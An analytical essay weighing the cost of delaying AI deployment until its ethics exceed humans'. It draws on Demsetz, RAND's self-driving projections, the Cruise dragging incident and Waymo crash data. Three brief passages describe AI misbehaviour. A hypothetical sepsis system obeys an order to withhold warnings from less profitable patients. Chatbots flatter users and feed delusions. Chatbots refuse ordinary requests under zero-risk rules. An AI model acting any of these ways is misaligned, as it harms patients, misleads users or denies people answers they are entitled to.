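# The opportunity cost of requiring better-than-human ethics before deploying AI

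## The argument against waiting for better-than-human ethics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, read medical scans and answer questions about health and tax, all of which used to need a person's judgment. Before such a system goes into use, a company, regulator or hospital has to decide what standard it must meet. Some people would release a system as soon as it does no worse than the staff it replaces. Others want it to behave more ethically than humans do before anyone uses it widely.

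The reason for the higher bar is that one AI system can affect far more people and decisions than one person can. A careless doctor harms her own patients, while a fault in a popular model recurs in every hospital that runs it. Lobel, in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), quotes a 2022 American bill whose drafters feared that automated decision programs could "exponentially amplify safety risks, unintentional errors, harmful bias" and dangerous design choices.

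Opponents answer that waiting hurts people too. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system already errs less often than the people who do the job now.
2. If the system stays out of use, those people go on doing the job, so the worse option stays in place.
3. No available option, human or machine, meets the bar of better-than-human ethics.
4. Therefore the bar costs more than it saves.

People who argue against waiting accuse the other side of the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a real option because it falls short of an ideal that no available option meets.

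The argument assumes that a system errs less than people do but fails a test of being ethically better than people. Both claims can hold only if the error rate and the ethics test measure different things, and then a defender needs to explain why making fewer errors should settle a question about ethics. The conclusion also depends on total harm, while the premises compare only how often errors occur. A system that errs less often may make more serious errors, or may fail the same group of people every time.

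### What a delay gives up

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up in making a choice. Here it is the good that a withheld AI system would have done. Suppose the hospitals in a region treat 1,000 patients a month who are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Staff miss 50 of them, and a warning system would miss 30. A health authority that withholds the system while hoping for a better one gives up 20 timely diagnoses a month, or 240 a year, leaving aside the cost of buying and running the system. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have done a much more detailed calculation of this kind for self-driving cars.

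Nobody can identify the 240 patients harmed by waiting, because they look like ordinary missed cases in the hospital's records. Patients harmed by early release would be much easier to identify. If the system catches 35 patients a month whom staff would have missed, and misses 15 whom staff would have caught, the net gain is still 20, but 15 families can blame the system. Whether the gain to the other patients answers those families' complaint is a separate dispute.

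The calculation also depends on the baseline, which might be the average person, a careful professional, the person the system actually replaces, or no service at all. A system that misses 3% of cases would do harm on the region's best ward, where staff miss only 2%, but almost any warning would be better than none in a clinic with no trained staff at night.

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the software usability specialist Jakob Nielsen proposes that a system should pass once it scores higher on a task than the average person who normally does it. The best expert in the world is irrelevant, he argues, because most people will never meet that expert, and in remote parts of poor countries there may be no one available at all. This is a good reply to anyone who compares a rural chatbot with a professor of medicine. It works less well inside a single hospital, where staff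 differ in skill and installing a system that is only better than average can make care worse on the best ward.

### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The charge of nirvana fallacy comes from economics. In "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969), Harold Demsetz attacked what he called the nirvana approach to public policy. People who take this approach, he wrote, "seek to discover discrepancies between the ideal and the real", and where they find one, they conclude that the real arrangement is inefficient (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). Demsetz wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other instead.

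Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel Prize. Arrow had argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, so the government or some other body outside the profit system should pay for research. Demsetz accused him of three fallacies. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes through them in turn and plainly sides with Demsetz.

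In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, a critic finds faults in one option and recommends the other without examining it. Arrow had examined the market closely but, Demsetz thought, had assumed that government would do better. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. Arrow had discussed some problems of government funding towards the end of his paper, but Demsetz complained that they did not lead him to reconsider his verdict on the market.

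The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat a remedy as if it cost nothing. Arrow pointed out that the economy lacked a proper market in commodity options, which are contracts to deliver goods only if a stated event occurs. Such a market would let inventors pass their risks to others, and Arrow counted its absence as a failure. Demsetz replied that marketing these contracts costs money. If they cost more than the protection is worth, an economy loses nothing by going without them.

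"The people could be different" is the mistake of judging an arrangement by how well it would work if the people in it behaved better. People with insurance take less care, which economists call moral hazard, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Arrow saw this incomplete cover as a defect, but Demsetz considered the carelessness one more cost of providing insurance. He observed that mining companies leave ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig out, and that nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

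The case for withholding an AI system until its ethics are better than human depends on how well the people who would keep doing the job do it, what harm the delay causes and to whom, and whether the plan assumes that human staff will be less tired or less prejudiced than they are. The same questions apply to the case for releasing it. A developer who lists the failings of doctors and then recommends a chatbot has assessed only the doctors. A hospital that expects nurses to catch the chatbot's mistakes, shift after shift, is assuming that its nurses are more vigilant than they are.

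In the same passage, Demsetz allowed that an economist may use an ideal norm as a measure, provided that she applies it to every practical alternative and prefers the one that falls least short. By that rule, ideal ethical conduct is a sound standard for scoring both an AI system and the staff it would replace. His objection applies when policymakers require only the AI system to meet that standard before it can be deployed.

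### From economics to AI policy

Lobel, a law professor, made much of this case about AI in 2023. She objects that American and European lawmakers treat human decision-making as the gold standard and assume that only the use of machines needs justifying. The errors she lists include holding humans and machines to different standards, neglecting scarcity, treating AI as if it were fixed, and seeing adoption and a ban as the only choices. She grants that worries about AI's failures have a basis, but she asks governments to compare costs and benefits, including the cost of leaving AI unused.

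Jiawei Zhang, a doctoral researcher in law at Berkeley and Munich, draws directly on Demsetz in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) and finds all three fallacies in current proposals. He gives two examples of the grass-is-greener fallacy. One is the belief that people are more reliable than machines, which he traces partly to "algorithm aversion" (a preference for inferior human decisions over superior algorithmic ones). The other is the belief that governments control AI risks better than companies do. He argues that showing AI is unreliable does not justify human oversight unless someone also shows that the overseers improve the outcome.

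Zhang's example of the free lunch is China's 2023 rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. He reads Article 4 as a zero-risk standard because it lists so many forbidden outputs that no provider could be sure of complying. Providers respond by making their chatbots refuse requests, and the public loses answers it wanted. Zhang doesn't estimate the size of that loss, so the example identifies a possible harm from the rule but doesn't show that it outweighs the harm the rule prevents.

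His examples of "people could be different" are proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth, and rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. He says that people speak carelessly, and that the models learn from what people have written. Human reasoning is opaque too, and people often justify their decisions with reasons that played little part in those decisions.

Zhang says at the end that he challenges no specific proposal, only the reasoning behind such proposals. This limits how far his essay supports the argument against the bar, because a proposal can rest on bad reasoning and still be right. He also writes that before regulating, policymakers must identify how AI "enhances or magnifies" existing risks. People who worry about AI's reach would say this supports their view, because prejudice is an old risk and a single prejudiced model that screens every applicant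 in a country magnifies it.

His confidence in companies is also conditional. He writes that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and want it. Users notice a chatbot's clumsy answers and want them fixed, but applicants often can't detect unequal treatment because each sees only her own result.

### Who argues this way now

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes this argument in *Death by AI* (2026), which begins with Kit Kat, a cat killed by a Waymo driverless taxi outside a San Francisco bar. Newspapers covered the death at length, and some people wanted the cars off the streets. Bloom thinks we should ask "how well these AIs perform compared to the alternatives", not whether a Waymo ever runs over a cat or a chatbot ever gives bad medical advice, because the answer to those questions will always be yes. Similarly, a car buyer who cares about safety compares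 the Honda Civic's record with those of other cars she might buy, rather than asking whether anyone has ever died in one.

Bloom blames two failures of rationality. People give too much weight to vivid cases, and they are attached to the way things are. To counter that attachment, he imagines a city where all taxis have always been self-driving and someone proposes bringing in human drivers, who sometimes drive drunk or assault their passengers. If the change would kill five more people a year, he says, those who campaigned for it would have blood on their hands. By the same reasoning, people who work to keep self-driving cars off the road bear some responsibility for the deaths that follow.

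The reversal is a good argument against mere habit. It is a weaker argument about AI in general because it assumes that the cars are safer. Bloom cites data to support that assumption, and he says he would love to see studies comparing chatbots with human doctors. Applying his rule therefore requires a comparison, and without one the rule supports release no more than delay.

He may also dismiss vivid cases too quickly. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's long list of crimes by cardiologists, which doesn't show whether cardiologists are worse than other doctors. But one cardiologist's fraud is little evidence about the next cardiologist, while one car's failure to notice an animal under its bumper is good evidence about every car with the same sensors and software. That failure is still no evidence about how those cars compare with human drivers.

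Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much broader claim in October 2026, when he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026), he would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. In a longer quotation in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), Altman connects the remark with his preference for lighter regulation and says that bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience".

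JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, replied that Altman should not be deciding on humanity's behalf which bad things it has to accept, according to a paraphrase in Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* (2026). Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made the same objection, saying he "didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us", according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026). Neither governor addresses whether early release saves lives on balance. One could accept that it does and still deny that the head of a company that gains from release should decide for everyone else.

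"What 'bad things' should we accept to advance AI?" Senator Bernie Sanders asked in his reply, printed in Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis? Mass Extinction?'* (2026). He suggested possibilities from tens of millions of lost jobs to mass extinction, and called for a pause on advanced AI. Extinction surely belongs among the catastrophic risks that Altman had already excluded. The rest of the question stands, because Altman didn't say how much harm he would accept or what he would compare it with. The International Business Times reports him saying that people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI, but a count of good and bad acts doesn't measure how bad the worst of them are. Bloom's point about leaving a worse option in place also has no obvious counterpart in Altman's case, because Bloom compares two ways of providing a taxi ride, while Altman weighs the benefits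 of a whole technology against scams and hacks that may replace nothing at all.

### When the charge fits

The charge of fallacy is fair when no system will ever meet the required standard. If a regulator requires that a medical chatbot never give harmful advice, no chatbot will ever qualify, and the choice is between an imperfect chatbot and whatever patients do without one. The rule amounts to a ban, and the regulator should have to defend it as a ban and account for the losses.

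Requiring AI to meet a bar that developers could reach in a year is not a nirvana fallacy, though someone who defends the delay may be wrong about dates or quantities. "Release it now" and "release it in a year" are both real options, and Demsetz's method would compare them. In the sepsis example, suppose that a system which misses only 10 cases in 1,000 will be ready in twelve months. Waiting for it would mean 240 fewer diagnoses. The better system would then catch 20 more cases a month than the present one, so it would need a further year to make up the loss. Even then, the gain is a reason to wait only if early release would keep the better system out. If the hospitals could install the present system today and replace it next year, they should.

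The argument depends a good deal on what "better than human" means. A system might soon behave more ethically than the average clerk on an average day, or may already, but it may never surpass the wisest person at her best. Opponents of the requirement tend to attack the stricter standard, which some defenders probably hold, but a regulator could adopt the weaker one.

Expected progress in AI partly weakens the case for quick release. Nielsen often argues for speed by saying that today's AI is the worst we will ever have. If he is right, strict ethical standards will come within reach sooner, and the claim that no available option meets them will not stay true for long. Lobel's warning against treating AI as fixed applies to people who call a standard unattainable as well as to people who call a flaw permanent.

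### Errors and ethics

The premises are still puzzling because they describe a system that makes fewer errors than people but fails a test of better-than-human ethics. The sepsis system can show how this happens.

A system's accuracy is how often it gets the right result on a task whose results someone can check. A hospital warning system that misses 30 patients where staff miss 50 is more accurate than the staff, and blood tests can confirm this within days. Moral reliability is how often a system acts as it ethically should, including when someone tempts, pressures or instructs it to do otherwise. Suppose intensive care is full and a manager instructs the system to hold back warnings about the patients whose treatment earns the hospital least. Some nurses would refuse. The system might comply every time, and its excellent record on ordinary days would not show this. A moral standard concerns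 what the hospital owes the people a decision affects, such as fairness, reasons and someone who answers for it. A patient whom the system passed over may want an explanation and a person to take responsibility. The hospital can fail to provide either while its overall numbers improve.

People who argue against requiring better-than-human ethics usually draw a conclusion about ethics from figures on accuracy. Nielsen does this openly. He proposes to settle whether a machine can show empathy by asking the people it deals with to rate their treatment from 1 to 7, treating the machine itself as a black box. These ratings are a useful measure of how people feel about a conversation, but a system that flatters its users would get high ratings too. Bloom lists flattery among the design flaws that companies should fix, because it may feed some users' delusions.

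Counting outcomes captures the ethics of some jobs better than others. A count of crashes and injuries covers most of what is morally at stake in a taxi ride, so self-driving cars are a good example for opponents of requiring better-than-human ethics. It is much harder to decide what to count for a chatbot that a distressed teenager confides in, where the right response may be to refuse the teenager's request.

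## How the cost of waiting is calculated

The sepsis example multiplied a monthly gain by the number of months a hospital waits. Researchers have done a fuller version of the same sum for self-driving cars, where most people agree on the main thing to count. The cost of one year's delay is the number of deaths that the cars would have avoided in that year:

> deaths avoided in a year = miles driven × share of miles the cars take over × (human death rate − cars' death rate)

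Both death rates are deaths per mile, so miles driven times the human death rate gives total road deaths. The deaths avoided therefore equal total deaths times the cars' share of the miles times the percentage by which the cars are safer. If 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, cars that take over 10% of the miles and are 10% safer than human drivers avoid 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 deaths a year. If they are 90% safer, they avoid 3,600.

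The real American total is now a little lower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles. With that total, the two answers become about 370 and 3,300. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

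As road deaths fall, each year of delay leads to fewer avoidable deaths, and any standard that a regulator defines by comparison with human drivers becomes stricter. In 2021 the US road death rate was 1.38 per 100 million miles, so a car that was 10% safer would have had a rate of 1.24. By 2025 a car with that rate would have been more dangerous than the average driver.

Death rates differ between states, as they do between hospital wards. In 2025 there were 0.57 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi. A car with a rate of 0.99 everywhere would be 10% safer than the national average but would still add deaths in Massachusetts. A real car would probably do better on Massachusetts roads too, but nobody can tell from the national figure how much better.

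The cars' own death rate is the hardest input to know in advance. Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Until a fleet has driven that far, anyone who uses the formula has to partly guess this rate.

### RAND's projection

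*The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, published by RAND in November 2017, used this kind of calculation to compare three rules, which would allow self-driving cars to be sold once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves thought some people might consider cars that met either of the two stricter standards nearly perfect.

The researchers began with a future that has no self-driving cars. They chose how fast Americans' mileage would grow and how much safer ordinary cars would become, which gave the number of deaths each year. Then they added self-driving cars, choosing when the cars went on sale, how fast they took over the country's miles, how much extra travel they caused, how safe they were at first and later, and whether owners could upgrade a car they had already bought. The difference in deaths between the two futures was the number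 of lives saved. They repeated this for 500 combinations of assumptions.

The estimate depends most on two of those assumptions, how quickly people replace their old cars and how quickly the new cars improve. Kalra and Groves tied improvement to experience on the road. A car's software gets better as the fleet meets more kinds of road and weather, but in 2017 developers had only small test fleets with safety drivers at the wheel, so they were adding miles slowly. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that wide use would speed up the learning.

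The 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the combinations over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, but the passages it quotes from the study give hundreds of thousands in the short term and more than half a million in the long term. The gain can reach those higher figures under some assumptions.

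RAND's public account compares two scenarios. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection, so sales start in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, and the cars account for 80% of miles after only 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

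The extra half million lives saved by early release seem to come mostly from people already owning self-driving cars by the time the cars are close to perfect, rather than from accepting cars that are only slightly better than people. By a rough calculation, if deaths without self-driving cars stay at 40,000 a year, and adoption and safety rise at a steady rate between RAND's dates, early release avoids about 840,000 deaths by 2070. Only 57,000 of those are avoided before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

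Kalra and Groves presented the model as a tool for exploring assumptions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve, and that users have to supply those guesses. Some of the guesses have already proved wrong. No American could buy a self-driving car in 2020, and the rule in the strict scenario was not the reason. The federal guidelines of 2017 were voluntary, and the cars were much harder to build than companies had expected.

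The opportunity cost of a rule comes only from the delay that the rule itself causes. If a system would not have been ready until 2030 anyway, a rule that forbids it before 2030 has no opportunity cost. In RAND's strict scenario, the rule causes the whole 20-year delay.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither he nor his employers had influenced the study. The conclusions were milder than the headlines. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry, and she thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" the loosest and strictest rules.

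Another problem is the future with which the model compares self-driving cars. Bailey and Erickson (2019) complain in *Selling AI* that promoters draw attention away from other ways to reduce road deaths by presenting the cars as the only one. Recent figures partly support them. Annual American road deaths fell by 6,590 between 2021 and 2025, while self-driving cars drove a negligible share of the miles. That is a larger fall than cars 90% safer than human drivers would achieve by doing a tenth of the country's driving. Much of it was a recovery from a surge during the pandemic, since the 2025 total is close to that of 2019. Still, if the whole country had the death rate of Massachusetts, about 17,700 fewer people would die each year. A government can pursue safer roads and self-driving cars together, so there is still a cost to delaying the cars, but a government that cares about road deaths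 also has other measures it could speed up.

### Why early release nearly always wins

The sepsis example showed that hospitals should install a safer system today if they can replace it with a better one next year. The same reasoning applies to cars and anything else that already outperforms the people it would replace, as long as using it now does not delay the better version.

RAND's result follows much the same logic. Kalra and Groves found that, in the long run, waiting did at best about as well as early release, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible. Even in the most favourable case for waiting, where the better version arrives just as soon whether or not an earlier one is released, waiting only ties. The finding that early release won in every long-run combination of assumptions is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It shows which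 assumptions favour early release, not whether they are true.

Extra travel could reverse the result. If the cars are 10% safer per mile but so cheap that people travel more than 11% farther in them, more people die. The safety engineer Phil Koopman raises this possibility in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* and would rather count deaths per person than per mile. RAND's model lets users enter extra travel. Extra travel is also a slightly odd objection to the cars, since people presumably take the extra trips because they want them.

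The more important exceptions occur when early release makes later outcomes worse. A bad accident might turn the public against the whole technology, including its better versions. Developers might lose the chance to redesign the system, since a software update cannot, for example, add a missing sensor to a car. Or the first system might become hard to remove even when everyone knows its flaws.

The rough version of RAND's calculation can show how many lives are at stake. It uses the same straight lines and the same 40,000 deaths a year. The last row assumes that the first self-driving cars never improve and keep better ones off the road.

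| Policy | Deaths avoided by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020; cars improve to 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2040, when cars are already 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2020; cars stay 10% safer and block better ones | 96,000 |

Releasing early roughly doubles the number of lives saved if the cars improve and reduces that number by more than three-quarters if they don't, even though the cars are equally safe on the first day in both cases. A regulator should therefore consider whether a system will improve, as well as whether it beats the average human on the day of release.

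### Cruise and the fear of backlash

Of these dangers, Kalra worried most about backlash, and within six years a crash came close to testing that concern. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

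The fullest account of the incident is by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before then. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the staff who briefed the main regulators that day did not mention it. They played a video and waited for questions, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the dragging.

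The lawyers found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators, but they were working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had withheld footage (Michigan Public, 2023), and on October 24 it suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise had launched a service in Houston in the meantime. Days after the suspension, the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust", according to *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023).

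At its peak, Cruise gave up to 10,000 rides a week in four cities, and it planned to expand to more than a dozen others in 2024, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Instead it lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis. The accident was only one cause. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition.

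The best evidence about backlash is what happened to Cruise's competitors. In the month after Cruise's suspension, Waymo announced that it had given more than 700,000 driverless rides so far that year, according to The Robot Report (2023). By the time GM gave up on Cruise, Waymo had opened its service to anyone in an 80-square-mile area of Los Angeles and was preparing to start in Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, before the accident. Cruise's failure did not stop the industry. It may have slowed it, but nobody can observe how fast Waymo would have grown without the accident.

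The Cruise case is a weak guide to other systems for two reasons. First, passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo, whereas a health service that has bought one diagnostic system has no alternative already running, so a scandal could end the whole program. Second, the suspension had as much to do with Cruise's lack of candor as with its driving. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed, among other things, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Making Cruise wait until its cars were safer might have prevented the dragging, but it would not have changed that attitude.

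If Cruise's rides averaged five miles, its 10,000 rides a week came to 2.6 million miles a year. Human drivers cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance at the 2025 national rate, so even if Cruise's cars had been perfect, ending the service would lead to only about one additional death every 35 years. The claim that rules on robotaxis cause deaths therefore depends almost entirely on much bigger fleets in the future.

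Some commentators commonly argue that because robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, regulations holding them back are in effect killing people. Zipper (2026), a skeptic writing for Bloomberg, describes this reasoning. To judge it, one would need to know how much a given regulation delays the large fleets, which can't be inferred from the present accident rate.

### The drug lag

Economists had a similar argument about medicines in the 1970s. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring drug makers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In a 1973 evaluation of the law in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half. He concluded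 that patients were losing more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared when medicines became available in Britain and America, and the American delay became known as the drug lag. Critics of the FDA attributed the lag to the same imbalance as in the sepsis example, where only the victims of early release can be identified. Congress holds hearings about a harmful drug that an official approved, but not about a good one that she delayed, so an official who wants to keep her job will be too cautious.

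Defenders of the law replied that new drugs were becoming harder to find in other countries too, so Peltzman had blamed the law for some delay that would have happened anyway. The same problem affects RAND's 20-year wait for self-driving cars.

The point about blame applies only partly to AI. Deaths during a delay are as hard to see on the roads as in hospitals, but some prominent people have drawn attention to them. One was Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, the agency one would expect to be too cautious. In 2016 he complained that 35,200 people had died on the roads the year before, and asked how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars. Companies that want to sell self-driving cars also have a strong commercial reason to publicize such numbers.

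Drugs also differ from software in that they do not improve with use, so early approval brings nothing like the learning that dominates RAND's results. Doctors do learn about side effects, and may discover that a drug should never have been sold, as happened with thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the reports of birth defects arrived before she had approved it. Nobody could have calculated the cost of her delay at the time, because nobody knew that the drug did more harm than good.

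Software can change after release, which strengthens the case for early release but also weakens the evidence behind it. Koopman notes that every update, new piece of equipment or expansion into a new area can make a car's past record a poorer guide to its future performance. FDA-approved pills don't have this problem, because they are sold in the form that was tested.

### Wrongs with no common unit

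The calculations so far treat all deaths as equal. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls the argument from lives saved perhaps the strongest objection to research on the ethics of self-driving cars, but disputes this premise. If fewer people die in cars but more cyclists die, society may reject the change even if total deaths fall. Maximizing lives saved is a utilitarian aim, and people who are not utilitarians need a further reason to adopt it.

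Koopman tests this with an extreme case that he does not expect to happen. Every car in America becomes self-driving overnight and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit in a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. By the formula, the change saves 30,000 lives a year. Most people would be horrified, and Koopman thinks they would have good reason.

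A defender of the formula can reply that it only needs weights, such as counting a child as two adults or a pedestrian as two passengers. Koopman replies that any set of weights lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. He would instead require a car to pass several separate tests: it should do no more harm overall than human drivers, shift no extra risk onto an identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road. This seems more sensible than relying on one number, though applying the tests can also lead to more deaths. In his example, a regulator who banned the cars because of the crossings would be accepting 30,000 more deaths a year, and she ought to admit it. In practice, she would presumably order the company to fix the fault.

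Weights at least make sense when every harm being compared is a death. The woman in the Cruise accident survived, so a count of deaths gives the accident a score of zero. Counting injuries would fix that, but no one has a figure for what the company did the next day, when its staff did not tell regulators that the car had dragged her.

Outside driving, most of the wrongs that worry people can't be measured in the same unit as the benefits. Suppose a bank's lending system makes fewer bad loans than its staff did but turns down some good applicants because of where they live. The bank can estimate the money it saved and, if it looks, count the applicants it refused unfairly. But no number of good loans equals one unfair refusal in the way that ten avoided deaths equal ten other deaths, so subtracting one total from the other is meaningless. The bank or its regulator has to decide how much unfairness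 to accept for better lending, and it needs a reason other than the result of that subtraction.

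## Checking that a system outperforms what it would replace

The sepsis example assumed that the new system was better than the staff, and RAND's model relied on its users' guesses about how safe the cars would be. Actually comparing a system with people is harder, because their errors are often reported under different rules and the result can depend on which people the researcher picks. Driving has the best evidence of any field. Bail decisions illustrate the problem of unrecorded outcomes, and mental-health chatbots are sometimes the alternative to no service at all.

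### Waymo's own figures

On September 24, 2026, Waymo announced that its driverless taxis had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures cover 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

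Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the people hurt were inside the car. Its human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense streets have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. This last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

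Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could have made it one or eight. Even so, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to make one. Its mileage is close to the 275 million that RAND calculated, but RAND's figure applies to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Federal reports for the year to May 2026 include one fatal crash, according to Tucson.com's *Data* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo, but a fair comparison has to count the death because the human figures include deaths of the same kind. The formula for the cost of waiting therefore still lacks the cars' death rate, and the drop in serious injuries is the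 best available substitute.

### The insurers' study

Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage but judged the crashes themselves.

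The main difficulty in comparing crash rates is that self-driving car companies and human drivers report different things. A driver usually has to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many drivers don't report crashes even then, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Until June 2025, federal rules required self-driving car companies to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, so the raw totals can't be compared directly. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but nobody has a list of every minor collision that human drivers had.

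Teoh and his co-authors began with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. They then read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with nobody driving. These are the results, in crashes per million miles:

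| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The researchers' judgment about each description is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a crash that a person would have reported, which biased the comparison against Waymo.

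Austin looks like an exception because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. It had 2 crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had 1.9, which is too few to tell much about which is safer. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own data show 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it leaves Waymo's figure more than three times as high. The most likely reason is that the IIHS team used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the streets where its cars drive.

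Waymo's choice of benchmark is probably fairer, since its cars drive on difficult streets. But the choice matters because over half of the human crashes in Waymo's comparison come from San Francisco. Using the IIHS rate there, with the same adjustment for unreported crashes, would shrink the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. That is still much larger than the 10% improvement in RAND's early-release scenario.

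None of this applies to self-driving cars in general. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors publish little or none. A rough estimate is possible for Cruise. The IIHS team counted 41 reportable crashes of Cruise cars in driverless operation, and the company had driven a little over five million miles when it stopped. If those figures cover the same driving, Cruise's cars crashed about eight times per million miles, three times the human rate in San Francisco. A rule that approved every self-driving car because Waymo's cars are safe would have approved Cruise's too.

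### Slower roads and empty cars

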